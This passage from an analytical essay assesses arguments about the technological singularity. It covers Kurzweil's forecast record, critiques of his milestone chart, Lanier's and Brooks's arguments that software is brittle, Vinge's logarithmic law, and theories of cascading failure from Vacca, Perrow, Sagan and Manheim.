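Such a gradual ascent does not easily lead to a singularity. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, it will be about 23 times as high in 2045 as in 2000. That would be a very large change, but Kurzweil predicts "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. They would do a millennium of work in a year and use some of it to make themselves more intelligent still. Good and Solomonoff described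 this feedback, but it cannot be inferred from a chart of computer prices.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. According to its publisher's summary, AI will pass human level by the end of the decade and far surpass people during the 2030s, and by 2045 people will be able to connect their brains directly to AI and become a million times more intelligent. The summary calls this merger the singularity. The earlier book also described a merger, but it defined the singularity by the pace of change.

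Kurzweil's date for human-level AI may prove about right even though his favorite reason for it was wrong. In 2001 he thought that copying the brain's design was the most compelling way to get the software for it, and in 2005 he expected a detailed understanding of every brain region within two decades. Neuroscientists are nowhere near that. Developers built today's AI systems mostly by training large neural networks on text, a route Kurzweil had also mentioned in 2001, when he forecast that computers would learn by reading in the 2010s.

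### How his earlier predictions scored

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains detailed forecasts for 2009 and 2019, so people can check how reliable he is.

| Forecasts for | Judges | Statements | Right | In between | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil himself | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
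| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The first row comes from Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He counted 115 predictions as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. He thought this fair because the book dated its forecasts only by decade.

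Kurzweil was lenient even with the predictions he judged "entirely correct". He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be part of clothing and jewelry, and as evidence he cited music players worn on sleeves and a jacket with many pockets for gadgets. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces an earlier count in which he found 102 of 108 predictions from the same book, or 94%, correct or essentially correct. The score therefore depends partly on how one divides the text into separate predictions. Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of several futurists, notes that people often repeat the 86% figure. One of them is Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil.

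The other rows come from assessments that the researcher Stuart Armstrong organized or reported. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), volunteers rated the 2009 forecasts on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. The table combines "true" with "weakly true" and "false" with "weakly false". One volunteer rated all 172 statements, but giving every volunteer equal weight made little difference to the results. Malo Bourgon recruited a separate group through the volunteering site Youtopia, and its ratings were considerably harsher. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

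Armstrong collected 3,078 ratings of the 2019 forecasts from 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 52% of the ratings were plain "false" and 12% plain "true". The volunteers agreed unanimously on five predictions, all about convincing virtual reality, and rated all five false. They gave their best rating to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue.

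A score of 42% or 24% means little without a baseline. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told the volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. Many of the predictions are also likely to be right or wrong together, because several depend on the same trend in chips. Armstrong thought that most people's forecasts from 1999 would have done much worse. That seems likely, but nobody collected such forecasts at the time.

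When Kurzweil was wrong, he usually expected things too early. Some readers of the 2019 results suggested that he runs about ten years ahead of events, and others that he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Counting from 1999, correcting for the first error would move his date for human-level AI from 2029 to 2039, and correcting for the second would move it to 2059. However, one commenter on Armstrong's first assessment thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation did arrive, though late. If that pattern holds, his forecast for AI may be more accurate than his average prediction.

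Kurzweil's own standard would make his forecast hard to prove wrong. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. In Kurzweil's film about the singularity, an AI character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil says that Kapor would then win the money, but that his own vision would still be "essentially correct". This is a reasonable defense, since Kapor was not predicting a four-year delay, but the terms of the bet are the better standard for anyone planning around the date.

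### Where 2029 stands in 2026

Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks much less extreme now than it did in 2010, when even Chalmers expected a longer wait. In July 2026, the community forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) on the forecasting site Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Kurzweil's date falls between the two.

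Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked its panel about AGI, defined as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, experts gave a median date of 2050, and superforecasters, who have strong records on earlier questions, gave 2047.

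Much of the gap comes from differing definitions. A machine could pass a long Turing test and still be worse than a good accountant at accounting, so Kurzweil could win his bet decades before the institute's panel agreed that AGI had arrived. The institute also thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. On balance, 2029 is a reasonable date for a machine that passes for human in conversation, but an optimistic one for a machine that can do almost any desk job better than most professionals.

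### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's claim that acceleration goes back to the origin of life depends on a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots how long ago each great event happened against the time until the next one, with both scales in powers of ten. The points fall near a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and the first cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

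The biologist P. Z. Myers accused Kurzweil of picking events to fit the line. Some of the choices do look convenient. The telephone, electricity and radio share one point, as do art and early cities, while the computer and the personal computer each have their own. After the first animals, the biological events follow the human family tree through reptiles, mammals and primates, and leave out other branches.

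Kurzweil answers that the line does not depend on his choice of events. He plotted fifteen lists of key events from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration. The physicist Theodore Modis combined similar events from the lists into 28 clusters, which also showed the acceleration. This is a good reply to the charge of cherry-picking, but the lists are not fully independent, because several come from specialists in human origins and two come from Modis himself. The compilers could also all have noticed more detail in recent times.

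Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued that such a chart will put the singularity near the present whenever someone draws it. Suppose a historian lists one event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 900 years and 90 years, so history seems to have sped up tenfold. A historian who did the same in 1800 would get the same line, with the singularity apparently due in about 1800. Recent gaps also have to be short, because the event that ends a gap has already happened, so the gap between an invention from thirty years ago and its successor can be at most thirty years.

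The chart also shows hyperbolic growth, not the exponential growth in order and complexity that Kurzweil describes and his argument needs. Both scales are in powers of ten, so a line this steep means that each gap between events is a roughly constant share, about half, of the time left before the present. Growth of this kind reaches infinity at the date of the chart, which was 2005, not 2045.

Kurzweil's book partly answers this by arguing that acceleration matches common sense. A billion years ago, little happened even in a million years, while the Web went from invention to mass use within a decade. This is a fair reason to believe that change has sped up over the very long run, but it doesn't support any particular date. Kelly's objection does not apply to Kurzweil's computing chart, because the chart plots machines against calendar years and would look the same whoever drew it.

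### S-curves and patents

Although Modis helped compile the milestones, he rejects Kurzweil's reading of them. He says that "nothing in nature follows a pure exponential" and that real growth usually levels off in an S-curve. His examples are world population and American oil production, which both looked exponential before they slowed. Kurzweil calls the point where growth starts to look explosive the "knee" of the curve. Modis says that a quantity at the knee of an S-curve will grow only about another hundredfold.

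Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve but replies that the next technology starts a new one. The oil example later came to support this reply. American oil production fell for decades after 1970, but it passed its old peak in 2018 after drillers adopted hydraulic fracturing. One case doesn't show that a replacement will always come in time, and Kurzweil's projection requires many replacements. By his formula, computing per dollar rose by about 14 powers of ten during the twentieth century, through five successive computing methods. To match all human brains for $1,000 by 2049, as he forecast, it would have to rise by about 17 more powers of ten in half the time.

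In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner challenged the claim that technological progress is accelerating. He took about 7,200 important innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873 and then declined. He also found that American patents per head of the country's population peaked in 1915.

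Kurzweil dismissed the list of innovations as arbitrary, much the same complaint Myers had made about the milestone chart. Dividing by population is a bigger problem. The world had more than four times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so the rate per person could fall by three-quarters while the total stayed the same, and the speed of technological change depends on the total. Huebner's figures are more directly relevant to the mechanism. If better tools make inventors more productive, each person should produce more inventions over time, but by his count each person was producing fewer.

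## The argument from bad software

Kurzweil measured progress mainly in hardware, but machines that design better machines would also need good programs. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) argued that programs were hardly improving. Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, was attacking beliefs common among his colleagues, including that computers would overwhelm humanity in about 2020. Some of his objections concern consciousness and Darwin, but he asked readers to judge those separately from his claim that such forecasters confuse ideal computers with real ones.

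### Ideal computers and real ones

Lanier wrote that real computers, unlike ideal ones that do exactly what their designers intend, break for reasons people cannot always analyze and are hard to improve. His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990, indexing took about an hour. By 2000, he had a much faster laptop with a much larger disk, and indexing ran overnight.

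Lanier gave several reasons. Doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. For example, a program that compares every file with every other does about four times as much work when the number of files doubles. The parts of a machine also improve at different rates, and disks had grown faster than the connections that read them. Old code makes things worse. Software "breaks before it bends", so a small mismatch tends to stop a program altogether instead of slightly degrading it. Once other programs rely on a piece of code, changing it becomes risky and expensive, so programmers build on top of it instead. Lanier called this lock-in. Programmers could plan ahead to spare their successors this problem, but planning is slow, and hardware improves so fast that they are always in a hurry.

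Lock-in would also obstruct Good's intelligence explosion. Some of Lanier's colleagues imagined a neural network that ran on an ordinary operating system, grew with Moore's law until it had a moment of insight, and then rewrote the operating system. Lanier replied that in every known system, the parts that can change quickly cannot change much. Germs, for example, soon adapt to new drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

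He also thought that people hide the faults of software by adapting to it. Americans borrow money they do not need because the programs that calculate their credit ratings reward borrowing. Lanier compared this to the Turing test, which a machine may pass either because it has become more intelligent or because people have become less so.

Lanier expected a "planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would work at keeping the computers running, if hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre. He suggested in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (Lanier, 2000) that this might already be starting. *Time* had predicted in 1966 that automation would free Americans from working for a living by 2000. Productivity rose as expected, but people kept working, and Lanier thought that computer maintenance might be one of several reasons.

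He mainly feared inequality and did not predict collapse. He thought bad software would keep advanced medicine expensive, so that only the very rich might live far longer. He also called the maddening features of computers our species' "best insurance" for long-term survival, because software good enough to make such medicine cheap would also make biological weapons cheap.

### Kurzweil's reply

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) dismissed many of Lanier's arguments as anecdotes and engineering frustrations. He invited Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He said programs respond slowly because users keep demanding more functions, which use up each gain in speed.

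Kurzweil also gave figures for improvements in software. In 1985 a speech-recognition program cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and required three hours of training. By 2001 a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, handled continuous speech and required five minutes of training. His software development teams of three or four people could do in a few months what would have taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled every year.

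The six-year figure is one entrepreneur's estimate, and it supports much of Lanier's point. Over thirty years, doubling every year multiplies hardware about a billionfold, while doubling every six years multiplies productivity by 32. The speech programs improved much faster than Kurzweil's rate, which would bring only about a sixfold gain in sixteen years, so much of their improvement probably came from faster chips and a larger market.

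Still, the speech example helps Kurzweil in another way, because speech recognition uses statistical methods that learn from data and can turn extra computing power directly into better results. Kurzweil argued that such "self-organizing" methods can produce complicated behavior without the brittleness of explicit rules. He estimated that the human genome contains about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, yet this is enough to start a brain that organizes itself through experience. Programmers would therefore not have to write a mind line by line.

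Lanier thought it essentially impossible to make complex software that is both reliable and easy to modify, and said that people could only approximate this at great expense. Kurzweil denied that complex software must be unreliable, and pointed to programs that land airplanes and monitor patients in critical care. He knew of no plane crash that automated landing software had caused. This is good evidence against the broader claim that complex programs keep breaking down, but it doesn't refute Lanier, because the makers of landing software pay heavily to test it and must test it again when they change it.

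### Is software uniquely brittle?

Lanier returned to the subject in *The Gory Antigora* (Cato Unbound, 2006), where he contrasted software with DNA. A small change in a gene usually makes little or no difference to the body, so evolution can work by small steps, whereas a small change in a program too often crashes it and the programmer learns nothing. He wrote that if software stayed brittle, it would greatly dampen any very fast takeoff. He added that a program lasts only as long as the layers of software around it still match it exactly, and that many people have to work constantly to keep them matched. He said this was why NASA cannot read much of its own digital data.

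In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier*, Eric Raymond, a leading advocate of open-source software, argued that genes are brittle too. He said that changing a single letter in certain fruit fly genes can have drastic effects, and that we see few such failures in people because most of the victims die in the womb. This is a fair warning against judging only by the survivors. But Lanier had said only that small genetic changes are usually harmless, and Raymond gave no figures for how often they do harm.

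Raymond also called lock-in a myth. He argued that a company with a captive market has to keep raising its prices to satisfy investors, until its customers find it cheaper to leave. That may be true of companies, but Lanier was also worried about ideas, such as the division of data into files, which nobody has to pay for. Raymond had a better answer about files, which was that people would need something like them anyway to move information from place to place, so some old choices may survive because they were good.

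Raymond blamed the everyday frustrations of computing on Microsoft Windows. He had far less trouble with Linux than his neighbors had with Windows, and he concluded that making software robust was an engineering problem, though a rather difficult one. The comparison suggests that some bad software comes from bad engineering. But Linux is an awkward example to use against Lanier. It is modeled on Unix, which dates from about 1970, and Lanier had complained in both essays that programmers were still rebuilding Unix.

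### The engineers' view

Lanier thought the credibility of the singularity forecasts depended on whether software is unwieldy because of human error or by its nature. Engineers had long worried about unwieldy software. In 1968 more than fifty specialists from eleven countries met at a NATO-sponsored conference in Garmisch, Germany. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969) records their concern about late projects and the reliability of data systems that were becoming central to modern society.

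*Dijkstra's Crisis* (Haigh, 2010) recounts the usual story, in which the participants agreed that a "software crisis" was raging. In *Software Engineering Approaches*, Hellige (2006) considers the description of this crisis greatly exaggerated and notes that it came with recipes for solving it. Naur and Randell warned that their own report gave too little emphasis to the field's achievements. According to *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, packaged software has since been very successful, but some large systems built for a single customer still have problems much like those of 1968.

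In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) argued that much of the difficulty lies in software itself. He predicted that no single development would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He divided programming into an essential part, which is working out exactly what the program must do and testing whether the design is coherent, and an accidental part, which is expressing that design in a programming language and fitting it to a machine. The big gains of the past, such as those from better programming languages, had reduced only the accidental part. Removing all the accidental work would raise productivity tenfold only if it made up at least nine-tenths of the total effort.

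Brooks thought the essential part would always be hard, partly because large programs contain so little repetition. A builder can use the same beam a thousand times, but a programmer who needs the same code twice turns it into one routine. A larger program therefore has more kinds of parts, and its complexity grows faster than its size. Nobody can list all the states such a program might reach, let alone understand them. This supports Lanier's claim that real computers can fail for reasons nobody can analyze.

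But Brooks expected steady work on many fronts to bring the tenfold gain that no single invention would, and he thought the anomaly was hardware, which had improved a millionfold in thirty years. Kurzweil's estimate that programming productivity doubles every six years is compatible with Brooks's view, since it implies a rise of only about threefold in a decade. The two men hardly disagree about how fast programming was improving. Kurzweil thought this was fast enough, given self-organizing methods and a brain to copy.

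### Vinge's logarithmic law

Vinge, too, thought that bad software could prevent a singularity. He stated his logarithmic law in *Hardware Trends and Software Futures* (Vinge, 2005) and repeated it five months later in Vinge (2005), *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where he introduced it with a "maybe". If S stands for the greatest possible effectiveness of software and H for the effectiveness of the hardware, then

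S = c × log H

where c is a constant. Whenever H doubles, log H goes up by the same fixed amount, however large H already is. If H doubles every year, S therefore rises by the same amount every year. Exponential hardware yields software that improves only in a straight line.

The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its starting level, so c cancels out. The last row assumes that H starts at 64 units. Doubling every year for six years raises H to 64 × 64, which doubles log H. Software therefore keeps pace with Kurzweil's estimate for programmers' productivity over those six years.

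| Year | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 | 64 | 4,096 | 262,144 | 17 million | 1.1 billion |
| Software, Kurzweil's rate | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Software, Vinge's law | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

From that starting point, software under Vinge's law improves by 17% in the first year and by less than 3% in the thirtieth. Even these rates may be too high, because the law sets only a maximum. Vinge also expected hardware progress to level off eventually, since the physicists and materials scientists behind it need good software. Software progress would then slow even more.

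Vinge gave no measurements to support the law, and "effectiveness" has no agreed unit, so it has the same weakness as the growth equation for intelligence. If the law is right, a runaway is much less likely, but steady improvement could still let machines surpass people at particular tasks. Chess programs have gained a roughly constant number of rating points each time their speed doubled, and Deep Blue still beat the world champion.

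### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described the symptoms such a failure would have. Projects meant to exploit powerful new hardware fail so badly that money cannot disguise it. Large automated systems fail too. Human flight controllers occasionally run two aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once. Customers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. Memory and other simple hardware keep improving longest. People have superb entertainment, and enormous databases that they cannot exploit.

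Vinge called the early years of this period the "Age of Failed Dreams". He imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering old people's homes and asking where the singularity was. Some of the symptoms were already familiar in 2007. The Long Now Foundation hosted the talk, and its published summary, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (Vinge, 2007), mentions failed software projects at the FBI, the tax service and air traffic control.

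He then sketched three long-run scenarios. In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes nations back into nuclear confrontation, and a single "bad afternoon" of war eventually leads to extinction. In the "Golden Age", the population settles peacefully at around three billion, education and communication make people wiser, and longer lives give them a personal stake in the distant future. In the "Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly cause civilization to collapse or falter, but it recovers each time. Its heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost tools.

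Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. According to the foundation's summary, he thought it the most probable of the three scenarios, but in his own notes he did not compare it with nuclear war, which he also considered very plausible. He admitted that we know almost nothing about such cycles of collapse and recovery. He still regarded the singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

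War, environmental damage and natural disasters, not bad software, destroy civilization in these scenarios. Software matters because it never produces the superhuman minds that might have helped.

### Would bad software cause a breakdown?

Bad software could prevent a singularity without causing a breakdown. In Lanier's "planet of help desks" scenario, software is too poor to produce superhuman machines, but a vast workforce keeps it running, so failures cause only outages. A breakdown would also require that people depend on the software and that it fail too widely for them to repair in time.

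In his April 2005 talk, Vinge expected faulty programs and deliberate attacks to cause enormous disruptions, but he thought that software would not cause a complete failure as long as people used many different programs. He worried more about chips, because some semiconductor parts are so uniform and widespread that a single cause, such as an electromagnetic pulse, might disable them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. He suggested encouraging hobbyists who work without semiconductors, because they might save civilization even if they did not save many lives.

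Very bad software may be safer in one respect, because people are reluctant to give vital tasks to a program that crashes every day. They are more likely to trust a program that almost always works, and to discard the alternative. Lanier's example of credit ratings suggests that people may sometimes trust software too early, since they rearranged their finances around programs he considered plainly simplistic.

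The computer scientist David Parnas explained why trust in software can be misplaced. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on the computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American missile shield, and gave his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. If a bridge holds ten tons and twenty, an engineer can expect it to hold fifteen, because its behavior changes smoothly with the load. A programmer cannot predict untested cases this way, since one untried combination of inputs may send the program down a completely different path. Large programs usually become trustworthy only after long use under real conditions, as people find and fix the faults, but the missile shield could not have been tested realistically before a nuclear attack.

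Parnas's argument is strong for software that must work the first time in an emergency nobody can rehearse, but much weaker for a payroll program, which gets a realistic test every month.

### What machine-written software has changed

AI systems that write programs cast doubt on several of these premises. Lanier wrote that people had shown "absolutely no evidence" of being able to write the software that would start a runaway. Developers have since avoided much of that work by training large neural networks on text. Kurzweil was right that self-organizing methods could do what hand-written rules could not. The networks also improved greatly while running on ordinary operating systems, often Linux, so the slow layers of software held back the fast ones much less than Lanier expected.

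Brooks also doubted that AI would bring a tenfold gain, and he could not see how advances in image or speech recognition would make much difference to programming. Clark's report that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code makes these doubts look dated, but it does not disprove them. Brooks was asking about productivity, reliability and simplicity, and the amount of code measures none of these. If machines only turn designs into code faster, they remove accidental work. To prove Brooks wrong, they would also have to take over much of the essential work of deciding what a program should do and checking that it does it.

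Vinge's prediction about hardware demand has so far failed, because training neural networks takes so much computing power that developers want more chips. The planet of help desks also looks less likely, because a machine that can write a program can often repair one, so the supply of human maintainers may no longer be the limit.

Machine-written software has done less to undermine the premises behind predictions of a breakdown. AI systems still write ordinary code, and one wrong character can stop it from running. Lanier thought that some causes of bad software, such as the shortcuts that programmers take under pressure, might persist even if nonhuman agents wrote the code. Neural networks are less brittle than ordinary programs but even harder to analyze. In 2005 Vinge asked whether it was wise to trust life-critical tasks to software that people had trained or evolved. Whether AI makes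 software more reliable overall depends partly on how well machines can test the code they write, because they can already write it faster than people can read it.

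## The argument from tightly connected systems

Machines and programs that work well enough alone can cause one another to fail when connected. Roberto Vacca (1971), an Italian engineer who designed traffic-control systems, based a forecast of collapse on this possibility in *The Coming Dark Age (revisited)*. He expected the large technical systems of the rich countries to jam one another, stop together and leave about 450 million people dead.

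### Vacca's dark age

Vacca thought that power grids, telephone networks, railways and roads had grown beyond anyone's ability to manage them. Engineers design such systems for ordinary days because designing for the worst day costs too much. Connecting every pair among 100,000 telephone subscribers would take five billion lines, so a typical network let only about a fifth of its subscribers call at once. People also telephone when the mail stops and travel when the telephones fail, so each breakdown adds traffic to the systems that still work.

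Most of Vacca's evidence came from the northeastern United States. In November 1965 a grid failure there left 30 million people without electricity for up to fourteen hours and stranded 600,000 in the New York subway. Drivers could not refuel because gasoline pumps ran on electricity. Separate problems in 1969 and 1970 blocked telephones in New York and disrupted the Penn Central railway. Vacca asked what would happen if such failures coincided in a freezing January.

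In his scenario, jams on the roads and railways keep the next shift of air traffic controllers from reaching work. After nineteen hours on duty, a controller makes a mistake, and two airliners collide and break a high-voltage line. Other lines overload, and seven states lose power for days. Abandoned cars block the fire engines and snowplows. Cold, hunger and violence kill millions within two weeks, and then bubonic plague kills half the survivors.

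Vacca expected the dark age to begin between 1985 and 1995, probably in the United States or Japan, and to reach Europe a few years later. He expected it to halve the population of the industrial countries and last about a century. None of this happened. In notes he added in 2000, he admitted that he had been wrong about the date and that growth had continued steadily. He still considered the danger real, but now thought the issue was too complex for anyone to predict when a collapse might come. Without a date, his warning is more modest but also very hard to refute.

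He also noted in 2000 that Europe had never had a vast blackout, and credited this partly to better monitoring and automatic control. Three years later, nearly all of Italy lost power, though only for about a day.

The scenario depends largely on how likely one failure is to cause another. Suppose three systems each fail on one day in a thousand. All three will fail on the same day about once in 2.7 million years if the failures are independent, but about once in three years if the first always causes the other two. Vacca admitted that a pure coincidence might be extraordinarily unlikely, but in much of his story one failure causes the next, so the real figure would lie somewhere between these extremes, though he didn't estimate where.

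Kirkus Reviews (1973) complained that the book lacked solid economic analysis. Vacca thought a recession might postpone the crisis by slowing the growth of large systems, but the reviewer pointed out that cuts in maintenance and investment were a major cause of breakdowns. The reviewer also mocked Vacca's claim that the Penn Central failed because it was too big. Vacca's own account includes lost freight cars and bad real estate investments, which suggest poor management at least as much as size.

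### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more careful account of how small faults combine. He wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. One of his examples is a person who misses a job interview. A cracked coffeepot makes her late, and in her hurry she locks her keys in the apartment. A friend has the spare key, and the neighbor's car has broken down. The bus company has locked out its drivers, and without buses all the taxis are taken. Each failure is trivial and has a backup, but the backups fail too, and the buses and taxis are both unavailable because of the lockout.

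Perrow blamed such accidents on two properties, and *when accidents are normal* quotes his definitions. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another outside the normal production sequence, whether or not anyone intended them to. Tight coupling means there is "no slack or buffer or give" between two parts, so trouble in one directly affects the other. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but has plenty of slack. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, so its operators may have to act before they understand what is happening.

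At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

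Extra safety devices can make matters worse, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, causing a partial meltdown. Princeton University Press's summary of the updated edition of *Normal Accidents* gives Chernobyl as another example, because tests of a new safety system helped cause the disaster. These cases show that a safeguard can cause an accident, but knowing whether safeguards cause more accidents than they prevent would require a count of the accidents that never happened.

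Perrow also doubted that better management could solve the problem. The people on the spot in a complex system need freedom to improvise, but if the system is also tightly coupled, they need to follow central orders at once because there is no time for discussion. He thought an organization could not meet both needs.

### The high-reliability reply

A Berkeley group that included the political scientist Todd La Porte and the organizational researcher Karlene Roberts studied organizations that seemed to combine central control with local decision-making. These included air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets about a minute apart on a crowded deck. The crews follow a strict hierarchy in quiet periods. When the pace rises, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decisions, and even a junior sailor can stop a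 landing. The researchers attributed the organizations' good safety records to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting mistakes without fear of punishment.

This is good evidence that organization matters, but it is less clear that these systems are as dangerous as Perrow's worst cases. Air traffic controllers have slack that reactor operators lack, because they keep aircraft miles apart and can hold them on the ground. Perrow himself thought that better organization and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on an American patient-safety site, therefore makes him sound too fatalistic when it describes major accidents in such settings as becoming more likely over time whatever people do to increase safety.

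The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that seemed to favor the high-reliability school, since the military had spent heavily on safety and no weapon had exploded by accident. But he found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on a fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

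Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. The close calls show that an absence of disasters can owe a lot to luck, and that an alarm can create a danger of its own. Defenders of the high-reliability school can reply that somebody caught each mistake in time. The history cannot fully settle the dispute, because Perrow called accidents inevitable without saying how often to expect them.

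### Manheim's fragile world hypothesis

The accidents Perrow studied destroyed reactors, ships and aircraft, but none caused a society to collapse. Manheim tries to extend the argument to civilization as a whole. He hypothesizes that if technology develops indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

Manheim offers this as an addition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Manheim argues that civilization could collapse without a black ball if useful technologies pile up until they are too fragile to support the people who rely on them.

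The hypothesis has three assumptions:

1. In at least one critical system, such as farming, communication or transport, new technology keeps increasing efficiency at the expense of resilience.
2. Economic growth keeps absorbing people's efforts, so resources never become so abundant that resilience is easy to afford.
3. Weak points remain hard to find, so some failures come as a surprise.

Manheim says that showing any of these assumptions to be false would refute the hypothesis. Engineers might find technologies that make every critical system sturdier as well as more efficient, as distributed computing arguably does by spreading work over many machines. Great abundance might make backups possible everywhere, as in a scenario by the engineer Eric Drexler, though fierce competition could use up the surplus. Better methods might also reveal weak points in advance, letting people fix them one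 by one. Manheim considers the difficulty of finding weak points the most critical assumption, and mentions mathematical proofs that software is safe as one possible way to overcome this difficulty.

But a refutation would remove only the claim that collapse is inevitable. Manheim adds that a cascade could still happen if people relied on a few critical systems and improvements to those systems alone made them fragile enough.

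Fragility leads to collapse only under three further conditions, and Manheim finds some evidence for each.

People must first depend on complex systems that they cannot replace with simpler ones. One cause of this dependence is the lock-in that Lanier described in software. Manheim adds that factories stop making old hardware and that workers who knew the earlier methods retire.

Failures must also be rare enough that people can build far more than they can maintain or replace before one occurs. Serious security flaws can survive through many versions of a program. By the time one causes a disaster, the last safe version may be four or five versions back.

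Finally, the argument requires failures to spread from system to system or strike many at once. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers that had tried to protect their supply chains found that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory. In a study of firms in consumer goods, health care and manufacturing, 12% to 13% of direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further back. A shared method can be equally dangerous. Spectre, a family of security flaws, affected processors from different makers because they all used the same technique to predict which instruction would come next.

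These examples show that hidden connections are common. They are weaker evidence for collapse, because people can survive without metallic paint and a flaw in many processors does not stop them all at once.

### Why firms buy too little resilience

Manheim's economic argument is that resilience is partly a public good, something that benefits people who do not pay for it. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has little reason to prevent damage beyond that. Suppose a company worth $100 million provides a service whose failure would cost everyone else $10 billion. A backup system would cost $2 million a year and reduce the annual chance of failure from 1% to 0.5%. On average, the backup would save the company $500,000 a year and everyone else $50 million, so the company wouldn't buy it even though the total savings would far exceed the cost.

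This is a strong argument that markets alone will provide too little resilience. But governments often pay for public goods or require companies to provide them. The US Congress, for example, authorized mandatory reliability standards for the power grid in 2005. The argument supports a prediction of growing fragility only if regulators fall further behind.

Manheim also thinks that moderate spending on resilience can increase the risk of collapse. Such spending makes failures less frequent without eliminating them, so people have longer to build connections between systems before the next failure, which is then larger. This effect is plausible, since people trust a system that rarely fails, but not inevitable, because operators can find weak points by shutting parts down on purpose.

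Some writers on the singularity share this worry. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, argue that technology now changes society faster than people can understand the changes, so people base decisions on unreliable models, and those decisions make society less stable. They add that protecting a weak point can create new weakness, as when someone avoids using an injured limb for so long that it stiffens. The injury is an analogy, and they do not measure how often this happens in societies.

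### A thousand necessary parts

Manheim illustrates how dependence adds up with a simple formula. Suppose that a system needs all of its N parts, that they fail independently, and that part i has a chance Fᵢ of failing in a year. The chance that the system fails at least once in the year is

1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × ... × (1 − F_N)

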